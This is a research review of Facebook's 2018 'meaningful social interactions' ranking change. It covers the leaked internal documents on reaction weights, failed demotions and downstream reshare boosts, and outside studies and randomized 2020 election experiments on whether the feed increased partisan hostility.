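This is probably the clearest case of proxy failure in the leaked documents, because an available alternative produced a better feed by the company's own measures without reducing activity. It is also evidence against the simplest profit explanation, that Facebook kept the weight because anger was profitable. If removing the weight didn't reduce activity, the weight hadn't been earning the company anything, at least by 2020.

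But the reports don't give the size of the improvement, and some of it may have come from other changes Facebook made at about the same time. Facebook raised the weight of "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes, and it stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. All of the reported outcomes also describe what people saw, so they don't show whether a feed with less misinformation leaves its readers feeling warmer towards the other party.

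Critics thought the press had made far too much of the angry emoji. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, objects that "love" carried the same weight and that people used it about 25 times as often as "angry", the least used reaction. Techdirt rightly complains that the coverage could easily lead readers to believe Facebook had singled out anger for promotion.

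The bonus could still have done harm even though "love" was popular, because ranking depends on how posts compare with each other, and "love" reactions to wedding photos don't affect how two news stories compare. Suppose an accurate report on a new tax gets 100 likes, and a false story about the same tax gets 50 likes and 40 angry reactions. The false story wins by 250 points to 100 if "angry" is worth five points, but loses by 100 to 50 if "angry" is worth zero.

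Comments still mattered more than the emoji, as the original weights would suggest. Confederation noticed little effect from the reweighting. One of its videos, demanding a wall on the border, drew 1,900 likes and more than 1,000 comments. Even if just a tenth of the comments had been long, they would have outscored all the likes at the 2018 weights.

Facebook also adjusted the ranking using surveys that asked users which posts were worth their time. According to the company's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), it used them for links from May 2019 and for photos and videos from August. The answers gave the ranking a signal that didn't depend on whether a post provoked a response. Facebook kept the engagement terms and added this signal to them.

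### Why halving a bad post's score often failed

Facebook could also demote particular posts without changing the weights. In April 2019 it introduced a demotion for posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus found nothing in the documents about how the company used it or what it achieved.

Facebook typically demoted a post by multiplying its score by a fraction. If its models classified a post as bad, the system could cut the score in half. The average post scored a few hundred points. If the average was 300, a bad post with 400 points would drop to 200, below most of its competitors. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, so such a post stayed at the top of the feed. Facebook would have had to halve its score 22 times to bring it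 below 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Facebook used "civic" to mean politics and social issues.

Predicted probabilities can't exceed 1, so a weight of 30 can't produce a billion points on its own. The formula presumably multiplied several boosts together or included an unbounded quantity. The weight for live video, which Facebook wanted to promote, could reach 600 times that of a like. According to an internal document, this caused several low-quality videos to spread extremely rapidly. Facebook capped this weight at 60 immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

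This failure was partly an engineering mistake, since a cap on scores would have made the demotions work. Demotion failed on the bad posts that mattered most, those with enormous scores, while working on bad posts with ordinary scores, which few people would have seen anyway.

### Downstream MSI and the fixes Facebook refused

Downstream MSI, the boost for posts likely to do well further down a chain of reshares, could put a post high in someone's feed because of what other people might do with it later. Suppose Maria has a 2% chance of commenting on a post and a 1% chance of resharing it, and her reshare would lead to 20 comments from others. On average, she will write 0.02 comments herself and prompt 0.2 (0.01 × 20) from other people. If the formula valued all comments equally, the expected comments from people she may never have met would add ten times as much to the post's score as her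 own.

Staff proposed weakening this kind of boost more than once. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He argued that harmful posts went viral before Facebook could catch them. In later tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

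Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented Zuckerberg with the idea of extending the change to all content, and described the meeting to colleagues in an April 2020 memo. She reported that he was open to testing it but didn't think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition is circular. Stepanov's team wanted to remove a term from the ranking because it thought the score was promoting the wrong posts, and Zuckerberg wanted to judge the removal by the same score. His condition would have been sensible if MSI had measured users' welfare, but a fall in MSI wouldn't show whether it did, since fewer comments might mean that friends were talking less or that strangers were fighting less.

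There were reasonable grounds for hesitating. Removing the boost for all content would also hold back harmless posts, such as an appeal to find a missing child. The published accounts don't say how much MSI Facebook expected to lose. Frances Haugen gave a harsher account to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, testifying that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020" and that employees' bonuses still depended on MSI, according to Good Morning America. By then Facebook had removed it for civic and health posts. But if she is right about the bonuses, staff at every level had a personal reason to avoid changes that lowered the score.

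Facebook tested a wider removal at least once. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a one-month trial in most of the countries that the company considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. The trial assigned 3% of users to three test conditions and 1% to a control group. One condition removed a downstream model from the ranking of all posts, another slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the third demoted posts at least two reshares away from the original. According to the announcement, removing the boost only from civic posts wasn't enough because Facebook's software failed to recognise much of the civic content in many of these countries.

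The staff running the trial concluded that all three measures had proven effects on misinformation, but that only the two limits on reshares had proven effects on inflammatory content. The evidence that downstream MSI spread false posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spread hostile ones, though press accounts often treat false and hostile posts as the same thing.

The effect on MSI also made other changes harder to introduce. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a test in which a researcher stopped videos in the feed from playing automatically. The researcher thought this might be good for users' well-being but "difficult" to introduce widely, because it immediately reduced both MSI and long sessions. The drop in MSI is odd, because Facebook had introduced the score to get people away from passive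 video.

Facebook rejected some fixes unrelated to engagement because it feared political attack, so a better proxy would not have changed those decisions. The company had polled users about which news sources they trusted and planned to use the answers to favor high-quality news. According to an internal post from August 2019, it decided not to reduce low-quality news, to avoid accusations of bias against conservatives. A year later, for a similar reason, its public relations and policy staff apparently blocked a proposal to stop inserting posts from highly partisan pages into people's feeds.

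### The company's replies and the limits of the leak

Facebook's standard answer was that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions. In a statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), a spokesperson added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that meaningful engagement with friends was better for people's well-being than the alternative. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* published a reply to Haugen's complaints from Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, who said polarization was falling in some countries where Facebook use had grown.

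These are good arguments against the view that Facebook is the main cause of political hatred. They don't address the narrower criticism from its own staff, that one set of weights gave angry posts more reach than another set would have. That could be true even in a country where polarization was falling. The company also prepared employees to argue the broader point, with an internal "playbook" on polarization obtained by BuzzFeed News. It cited a range of academic studies but no recent data from Facebook's own research teams.

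Zuckerberg replied, in a post quoted by Fortune (2021), that he knew of no technology company that sets out to make people angry or depressed, and that "moral, business and product incentives all point in the opposite direction". He said elsewhere that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. He may well be right about the long run. The November 2018 memo also argued that outrage was bad for business in the end, and compared it to fast food. But a proxy can fail without anyone intending harm. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw the ranking, came close to conceding this when he told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimization "gets exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had a team to deal with it.

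The company also complained that reporters were reading too much into the documents, and at least one former employee agreed. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the integrity staff who worked on harmful content said that anyone at Facebook could post anything on the internal network, and that many of the supposed debates were off-the-cuff remarks by people who had no part in the decision. Because the published versions leave out names and job titles, readers often can't tell whether a comment came from an expert or from someone who was procrastinating.

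This warning applies to some of the evidence much more than the rest. One employee's comment under the April 2019 report, about watching their own mother become polarized, is an anecdote. Stepanov's memo is a first-hand account of a meeting where Stepanov presented the proposal. The report on the parties came from researchers assigned to talk to them, so it is good evidence of what the parties said and weaker evidence that the parties were right.

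Haugen also chose what to copy, and she used the material in legal complaints accusing Facebook of misleading its investors. Journalists then chose what to quote. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a Harvard archive with more than 800 of the documents has been open to registered users since October 2023. Outsiders can use it to check some of these choices, but it can't show them research that Haugen didn't copy.

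The complaints also came from people with something to gain, though their interests sometimes differed. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist in 2016, said the change was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump video. Peretti thought it rewarded divisive posts. Both men depended on Facebook for their audience and had seen some of their material lose reach.

Facebook's staff tracked comments, sessions, misinformation and users' opinions of their feeds. But the main articles on the score from the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and CNN report no experiment that randomly assigned users to a feed with or without MSI and then asked how they felt about the opposing party. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on partisan hostility. The internal evidence makes it likely that the formula increased the reach of posts that Facebook's own staff considered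 harmful, but it provides no estimate of how much, if at all, the formula increased affective polarization.

### Political content since 2021

By 2020 Facebook had its own reason to show less political content. An internal report that January warned that many users associated the platform with exhaustion, stress and anger, and that some blamed it for the loss of lifelong friends. Months before the presidential election, the company began to limit political content across the feed. According to Cameron and colleagues, it disclosed this only a week before the vote, apparently because senators had questioned Zuckerberg under oath.

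Facebook went further in 2021, after the Capitol riot, when it stopped recommending political groups and showed political posts less often. In August it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Facebook had thus accepted, for political posts, much of what its data scientists had been writing since 2018.

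For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and about 400,000 by 21 other large pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to the news posts fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages' posts rose by about 78%. News organisations were not posting less, and the researchers found no matching decline on other platforms or in Americans' overall use of news. They conclude that Facebook's ranking caused the drop, which was far larger than anything that followed the 2018 change.

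The researchers had to use reactions as a stand-in for views, and they studied news outlets, which also cover sport and the weather, rather than political posts specifically. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain without the ranking. The policy was also blunt, since good outlets lost heavily too, although low-quality ones lost the most. Demoting a whole subject reduces the harm a bad proxy can do there, but it hides useful reporting along with the outrage and doesn't make the proxy any better at distinguishing the two.

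In January 2025, after Trump's re-election, Meta relaxed its moderation rules and stopped demoting political content. Reactions to news began to rise again, especially for low-quality outlets. Talaga and colleagues' data end on 13 February 2025, too early to show whether the rise lasted.

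## Outside studies of the 2018 change

Unlike Facebook, outside researchers had no group of users who stayed on the old ranking, because by the spring of 2018 everyone they could observe had the new feed. They have had to compare Facebook before and after the change, in a year when the United States was also heading into bitter midterm elections.

If partisan sharing on Facebook rises by 20% between December and March, the cause may be the new ranking or unusually infuriating news. The ranking is the better explanation if the rise begins abruptly when the company changes the feed and nothing similar happens on Twitter. Researchers can also compare people who get their politics from Facebook with people who don't, but those groups differ in age and political interest and may react differently to the same events.

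### How far a shared article travels

Meta gives approved academics monthly counts for web links that users have shared at least 100 times. The counts show how often Americans in each of five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, saw and shared each link. In a draft from the London School of Economics, *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) used the counts for January 2017 to January 2019 to test whether the update changed who saw an article after someone shared it.

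He wanted to measure homophily, the extent to which people are connected to others like themselves. On Facebook, homophily depends partly on whom users befriend and partly on whose activity the company shows them. MSI changed whose activity users saw by giving less weight to interactions between people who weren't close.

Shaw couldn't see the network itself, so he inferred homophily from the counts. If very liberal users share an article in March, how many more people in each group see it in April? The difficulty is that the ranker may show liberals an article simply because it expects them to like it, whether or not anyone shared it. Shaw therefore controlled for how often the same group had already seen the article in March. For each pair of groups he estimated:

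views by group B next month = β × views by group B this month + (θ − χ × political distance from A to B) × shares by group A this month

Here θ is the number of extra views a share brings among people of the same politics, and χ is the number of those views lost with each step of political distance, so a higher χ means more homophily. With invented values of 20 for θ and 2 for χ, a share by a very liberal user brings 20 extra views among the very liberal and 12 among the very conservative, who are four steps away. If χ doubles to 4, the share brings only 4 extra views among the very conservative.

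Shaw's monthly estimates of χ climbed for about three months from January 2018, which fits Facebook's statement that the changes would arrive gradually. Every estimate after the update was higher than every estimate before it. Shaw reports a rise of 117%, but this probably understates his result. He reads a coefficient of 1.17 on a logarithmic scale directly as a percentage, which is accurate only for small changes. A coefficient of that size means that homophily more than tripled.

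He then looked at three features of the news people shared. The table gives each one's elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when homophily rises by 1%. The last column combines the elasticity with the measured rise in homophily to give the total change around the update.

| Outcome | Elasticity | Implied change at the update |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for sharing congenial news | 0.44 | about 67% |
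| Lead of less reliable outlets over more reliable ones | 0.39 | about 57% |
| Average divisiveness of shared articles | 0.05 | about 6% |

"Congenial" news comes from an outlet whose politics match the user's. Shaw measured the preference for congenial news among people who had already seen the article, so the measure doesn't rise merely because conservatives see more of Fox News.

The result on reliability has the best support. Among 35 large outlets, those below a certain reliability score gained roughly a fifth in shares, and those above it lost roughly a fifth. Between January and March 2018, the less reliable group's portion of all news sharing rose from 7.7% to 8.6%, while the more reliable group's fell from 4.7% to 3.6%. Visits to the outlets' own websites and Google searches for them did not split this way, so a general shift in what Americans wanted to read is unlikely to explain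 the result. Facebook introduced another update at the same time to favor trusted news sources, but if anything that should have helped the outlets that lost shares.

The score measures public trust more than reliability, however. It comes mainly from a 2017 survey of the American public, which put CNN, NBC and CBS on the unreliable side of the cutoff and BuzzFeed below the conspiracy site Infowars. Shaw ran a check with experts' ratings, but the main result is about outlets that the public trusted less.

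Divisiveness is the measure closest to partisan hostility, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Shaw had a language model rate a sample of headlines from 1 to 10, then trained a cheaper model on those ratings to score the rest. A headline about a new M&M's flavor got a 1, and one mocking "Liberal Snowflakes" over the Paris climate accord got a 10. The cheaper model did particularly badly on headlines at either end of the scale. Shaw advises more caution about the divisiveness result, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when he compares only the three months on either side of the update.

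The elasticities also depend on the assumption that homophily caused all of the change in sharing at the update. This is hard to accept because the update also put heavy weights on comments and reshares, which could have changed what people saw and shared even if homophily had stayed the same. Shaw's evidence that sharing changed when the feed did is much stronger than his evidence that homophily was the reason.

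### More partisan sharing from the same beliefs

Shaw found that the news in people's feeds did not become more like-minded at the update. He thinks this is because Facebook showed fewer posts from publishers, which users had mostly followed because they agreed with them. So people became more eager to share like-minded news without seeing more of it, which makes it less likely that seeing such news had changed their minds.

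His explanation is that people care how their friends will respond. He adapts a model by the economists Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, in which a user gains from sharing something true, loses from sharing something false, gains each time others reshare the post and loses each time someone objects. Suppose a conservative half believes a story about voter fraud. If his post reaches friends of every political kind, ten may reshare it and ten may object. If the feed sends it mainly to other conservatives, perhaps eighteen reshare it and two object, so he has more reason to post it even though he believes it no more than before.

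Shaw calls this an "agitation bubble". He points out that it fits the results of an experiment during the 2020 election, in which reshared news had no detectable effect on users' beliefs. If he is right, a feed could make public argument more partisan without changing the opinions people report in surveys.

Shaw's data don't rule out a more mundane explanation. The new ranking favored posts that its models expected a user to reshare. If those predictions simply counted for more in choosing posts, people would share more of what they saw, especially congenial news, without becoming any bolder. Shaw finds that shares per view rose for nearly all the outlets, as both explanations predict. The ranking would be responsible for the extra partisan sharing in either case, but it would have changed how people behave only if Shaw's explanation is right.

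### The breaks in 2018 and 2020

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* follows the same kind of data through December 2020, for 1,231 news sites. The researchers fitted straight-line trends to the monthly totals and used a statistical procedure to find the months when the slope changed. They found two changes, with engagement falling until the end of 2017, rising from early 2018 until early 2020, and then falling again. Links to other kinds of sites followed much the same pattern.

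This is good outside support for Facebook's internal finding that the proxy rose. The decline that had worried the company reversed at about the time it changed the feed, and not just for news.

How the news itself changed is less clear. In the study's data, the gap between the average political leaning of the sites conservatives clicked on and that of the sites liberals clicked on had been shrinking, but it widened moderately after the 2018 break. The share of clicks on low-quality sites dropped suddenly around March 2018, when one set of poorly rated sites almost vanished from the data, and then climbed back.

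The 2020 break doesn't fit easily with any simple account of engagement weights. By then Facebook was reducing the boost for reshares, roughly the opposite of its 2018 change. Engagement fell, as expected, but the political gap widened by more than in 2018 and low-quality sites regained about 30% of clicks. The researchers suggest that comments, which come disproportionately from users at the political extremes, may have mattered more once reshares mattered less. The pandemic also began that spring. The researchers make no causal claim about either break and say that their data don't measure how people feel about the other party.

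All these studies depend on the accuracy of Meta's data. In September 2021 it emerged that the company had left out data on American users whose politics it hadn't classified. These users account for more than half of engagement. Meta reportedly corrected the data afterwards.

*Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu, provides evidence against the idea that the 2018 change greatly increased false news on Facebook. It tracked 569 false news sites from January 2015 to July 2018. Interactions with these sites rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook while continuing to rise on Twitter. This doesn't contradict Shaw, who studied large mainstream outlets, because Facebook could have been suppressing the worst sites while its ranking helped the less trusted of the large outlets. But in its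 first six months, MSI evidently didn't offset whatever was reducing interactions with the false news sites.

### Surveys of people who use Facebook for politics

Neither set of link data measures hostility between parties. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio come closer to doing so in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), where they model why the change might increase hostility and use surveys to check whether it did.

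In the model, people look for news about some uncertain fact, such as the benefit of a vaccine. They mostly click on articles that fit what they already think, and they click more often on articles near the top of the page. Some then "highlight" an article by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to their own view. People with extreme views do this far more often. In the simplest version, a reader in the middle never highlights anything, while a reader one standard deviation from the middle highlights an article close to their view 39% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figure is 86%.

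The platform ranks articles by popularity. A click adds one point, and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η points, where the platform chooses the bonus η. Suppose a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, but readers highlight the moderate one 5 times and the extreme one 20 times. With no bonus, they tie at 100 points. With a bonus of 10, the extreme article leads by 300 to 150, moves up the page and gets more clicks, including from people who would never have highlighted it. Total engagement rises because extreme readers find more to endorse, but the average article people read is further from the truth.

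In the model, the bonus that maximises engagement is therefore higher than the one that is best for society, and Germano and colleagues suggest lowering it with a tax on likes and shares. They treat the 2018 update as an increase in η.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that extreme users endorse more. The Facebook link data support this assumption for likes and comments but only weakly for shares. The model also leaves out the behavior that worried Facebook's staff most, which is commenting on an article to attack it. It therefore shows that a feed could become more extreme even if every reaction were friendly.

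Germano and colleagues applied a difference-in-differences comparison to surveys from Italy and the United States, testing whether one group changed more than another over the same period. For example, if hostility rose by five points among people who use Facebook for politics and by two points among everyone else, the estimated effect of the update would be three points. In both countries, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely to report extreme positions and more affectively polarized after the update, relative to others.

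This is the most direct evidence from outside the company that the 2018 change made partisan feeling worse, and it is stronger for covering two countries with very different party systems. But the method works only if partisan feeling in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and Italy held a general election in March 2018, just as Facebook was introducing the new ranking. People who follow politics online may well have reacted to the campaign more strongly than people who watch it on television. The comparison would also miss any harm to people who don't use Facebook, for instance through nastier campaigning.

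### Local Republican and Democratic parties

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied the pages of more than a thousand local American parties in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*. Kissell (2022) reports the study's share counts in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*. In the first half of 2018, users shared Democratic parties' posts 222,297 times and Republican parties' posts 150,862 times. A year later, Democratic shares had more than tripled to 800,659, while Republican shares had risen elevenfold to 1,684,586. Republican parties were then getting twice as many shares as Democratic parties, although Democratic parties posted more often.

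Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Republican pages had no matching rise on Twitter. This makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation for the rise on Facebook, though the two sites had different users and a surge could have shown up on only one of them.

The main problem is the timing. In a statistical model, the rise began in autumn 2018, many months after MSI launched, whereas Shaw's measures moved within weeks. Facebook kept adjusting the score that year, so a later adjustment may have caused the rise. But the midterm elections were also that autumn, and Reuning and colleagues say only that it "seems possible" that the ranking caused the doubling.

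Meta called the finding "implausible". It argued that MSI had reduced public content, including posts from political parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election. The point about the election is good, but the point about public content is weaker, because a feed can contain less political material overall and still favor one party's posts. Either way, more shares for one party's local branches means that the party was heard more, which isn't evidence that anyone came to dislike the other side more.

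### How much the news in a feed affects party feeling

One randomized experiment happened to run while Facebook was introducing the new ranking. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in February and March 2018. Levy invited a random third to follow up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third to follow up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The rest received no invitation. About half of those invited followed at least one outlet, and Facebook's ranking then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

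Over the next two weeks, people offered outlets from the opposing side visited those outlets' websites 79% more often than the control group. Two months later, Levy asked participants to rate the parties on a feeling thermometer. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered congenial ones. Among those who followed the outlets, the estimate was 0.96 degrees. These thermometer results are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, though a broader index that included the thermometer moved in the same direction. Participants' opinions on political issues didn't change.

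Levy also found that over two weeks the feed showed people 64 extra posts from newly offered congenial outlets but only 31 from opposing ones. Part of this gap arose because fewer people chose to follow the opposing outlets, but the feed's ranking accounted for the largest part. People offered opposing outlets may also have used Facebook slightly less. If so, a ranker that maximises engagement would tend to show less opposing news, even if nobody designed it to do that.

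Everyone in the experiment had whatever ranking Facebook was running at the time, so the results don't measure MSI's effect. They do give an idea of how much changing the political mix of news can matter. Levy estimates that the party gap would shrink by 0.24 to 0.62 degrees if the news in people's Facebook feeds were as politically mixed as the news they read elsewhere online. Shaw found that feeds did not become more like-minded at the update, so MSI probably did little harm by changing that mix. If MSI increased hostility, it more likely did so through the tone of posts and comments.

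The outside studies therefore only partly meet two of the four tests for proxy failure, causation and harm to relations between the parties. Facebook's documents had already shown that it optimised a proxy, and the link data confirm that engagement rose. Shaw makes a good case that the update changed which news people shared, but a weaker case for how it did so. The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from the surveys that Germano and colleagues used, which none of the other studies can confirm.

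### Hostility without Facebook

Facebook's defenders can point to a much longer trend. According to Levy, the gap in Americans' feelings towards the two parties grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on whether one counts people who took the survey online. Facebook didn't exist for the first eight of those years, and polarization has grown most among older Americans, who use social media least. (Research that Levy cites suggests that broadband access may increase partisan hostility, so the evidence on the internet as a whole is not all on one side.)

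In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, the economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared hostility between parties in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. It grew fastest in the United States and fell in six of the others. People in all twelve countries took up the internet and social media, so these can't fully explain why hostility rose in some countries and fell in others. Causes more particular to the United States, such as partisan cable news or the sorting of racial and religious groups into opposing parties, fit the pattern better.

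These comparisons support Facebook's standard defense that it isn't the main source of political hatred, but they are nearly useless for judging the 2018 change. If the new weights made American Facebook users one degree colder towards the other party than the old weights would have, the effect would be as large as the one Levy found among people who followed new outlets, and it would matter across a whole country. But the main American survey behind these trends is conducted around elections, years apart, and nobody could isolate a one-degree effect in the middle of Donald Trump's first term.

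## The Facebook and Instagram experiments during the 2020 US election

Randomized experiments can detect much smaller effects than national surveys, because the treatment and control groups live through the same news. In the autumn of 2020, a team of university researchers and Meta employees ran four such experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the presidential election. The experiments changed what people saw, sometimes drastically, but none had a statistically significant effect on affective polarization. These results are the best evidence against the view that Facebook's feed was making Americans hate each other.

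Meta paid for the research but could not block the results, and the academics took no money for their work. They registered their analysis plans before they saw the data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous. But he thought that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

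| Change | People | Length | Use of the platform | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, plus an Instagram group | 3 months | Time on Facebook down about 21% | No significant effect |
| No reshared posts | Facebook users, from a pool of 193,880 who consented | 3 months | Time down about 5% | No significant effect |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No significant change in time | No significant effect |
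| Deactivated account | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the control group | Days of use down about 83% | Down 0.031 SD (Facebook) and 0.030 SD (Instagram), not significant after correction |

### A chronological feed with less incivility and more untrustworthy posts

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) gives the main figures. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed. But it raised the share of political posts by 15%, from 13.5%, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from 2.6% to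 about 4.4%. On Instagram, the political and untrustworthy shares rose by less, and incivility didn't fall.

Differences between the two feeds could explain this mixture. Facebook's ranking promoted posts that drew comments, which probably helped uncivil posts, but it also demoted sources that had repeatedly posted false claims. A chronological feed does neither, and it favors accounts that post often, as news outlets and political pages do.

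The chronological feed also cut participants' time on Facebook by about a fifth, from 73% above the average for American users to 37% above it. Some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. If the number of posts people saw fell by the same proportion as their time on Facebook, they would have seen about 9% fewer political posts, even though politics made up a larger share of the feed. They would also have seen a third more untrustworthy posts and less than half as many uncivil ones.

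This cut in incivility had no detectable effect on feelings toward the parties, even though it was proportionally large. Facebook users in the project's experiments saw roughly 270 posts on a typical day, so the number of uncivil posts fell only from about nine a day to about four. Facebook's incivility classifier also wasn't designed to detect partisan hostility as such. It would flag a stranger swearing about a football match and miss a polite post saying that the other party wants to destroy the country.

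The changes may also have offset each other. Less incivility could have made people a little warmer towards the other party while more politics and more dubious news made them a little colder, and the experiment measured only the combined effect. Piccardi and colleagues respond to this problem in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a later version of their paper on X, by changing only how high hostile political posts appear in the feed.

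A chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a feed designed around users' welfare. The result is good evidence that Facebook's ranking, as it ran that autumn, did not make partisan hostility noticeably worse than a chronological feed would have, but it is little evidence about how the ranking compares with better alternatives. Proxy failure requires only that one available alternative does better, so one convincing positive result can establish it, while a null result rules out only the alternative that the researchers tried.

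### Feeds without reshares or with fewer like-minded sources

The reshare experiment is closer to the 2018 change, since MSI and downstream MSI both favored reshares. The same lead researchers removed every reshared post from participants' feeds for three months. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, this cut the share of political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants clicked less on posts from partisan news sources. They also knew less about the news, because most of the political news people saw on Facebook came from reshares, and more of it was trustworthy than not.

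Affective polarization, views on the legitimacy of the election and support for political violence didn't change significantly. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Facebook's own staff that limiting reshares reduced misinformation and inflammatory posts. The staff measured what was in the feed, and the experiment confirms that reshares affect it. But it also suggests that the feed affects people's feelings much less than the staff's worries implied, at least over three months.

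Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber. Facebook already had a model that estimated each user's politics. For the treatment group, the researchers demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that the model classified as being on the user's side. They demoted these posts as strongly as they could without leaving some people with almost nothing to read.

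On a typical day, participants in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side rose from 21% of the feed to 28%, and posts from sources on neither side rose more. Nyhan and colleagues found almost no effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, and none of their 272 subgroup tests was significant after correction.

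The treatment changed the incivility of the feed much less than its political makeup. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, a drop of a little over one post a day. The result is therefore strong evidence against the echo-chamber theory of polarization but only weak evidence against the theory that hostile posts make people hostile.

Time on Facebook didn't fall significantly, so the company could apparently have made this change without losing much of people's attention. But when participants did see a post from their own side, they were more likely than the control group to comment on it or share it. A ranker that learns from engagement would therefore tend to show such posts more often, even though people spent about as much time on the app with fewer of them.

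### Paying people to leave

The last experiment tested the effect of leaving the platform entirely. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited people who used Facebook or Instagram for more than 15 minutes a day. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the control group $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Both groups therefore experienced leaving, and they differed for the remaining five weeks.

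The affective polarization index averaged three gaps in how people rated their own party and the other: how favorably they viewed each party's supporters, how favorably they viewed each party's candidates, and how smart they thought each side was. Leaving Facebook reduced the index by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.062 to almost exactly zero. Leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero.

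On its own, the Facebook result (p = 0.049) would just pass the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But Allcott and colleagues tested eight outcomes on each of two platforms. If there were no real effects and the sixteen tests were independent, at least one would still pass by luck more often than not. Allcott and colleagues rightly applied a preregistered correction for this, which left the result well short of significance. Still, two separate experiments produced nearly the same small estimate, which is mild evidence that the effect is real.

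Other effects were clearer. People who left Facebook were worse at recognising recent news events, took part less in politics online, and were less likely to believe some false stories, such as the claim that there were millions of fraudulent ballots. In the weeks after the payments ended and they got their accounts back, they spent 23% less time on Facebook than the control group.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that deactivation in the same experiments also improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which combines a French experiment from 2022 with earlier ones, puts the gain in well-being from leaving Facebook at 0.05 SD. Deactivation therefore had a measurable effect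 on users' welfare despite the null result on party feeling. But participants gave up the whole feed, including news from friends, so the gain can't be credited to the absence of engagement ranking.

### The smallest effects the experiments could detect

"No significant effect" can mean that an effect is tiny or that the study was too small to find it. These studies were large. For affective polarization, the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected among their participants was 0.019 SD. More cautiously, they rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of the eight attitudes. That bound has to cover the least precisely estimated attitude, vote choice and views of the candidates, and it comes from estimates weighted to represent Facebook users.

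Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to research that Allcott and colleagues cite. At that rate, 0.12 SD is nearly six years of growth, so the cautious bound does not rule out an effect that most people would call important. The sharper figure allows only an effect smaller than one year of growth.

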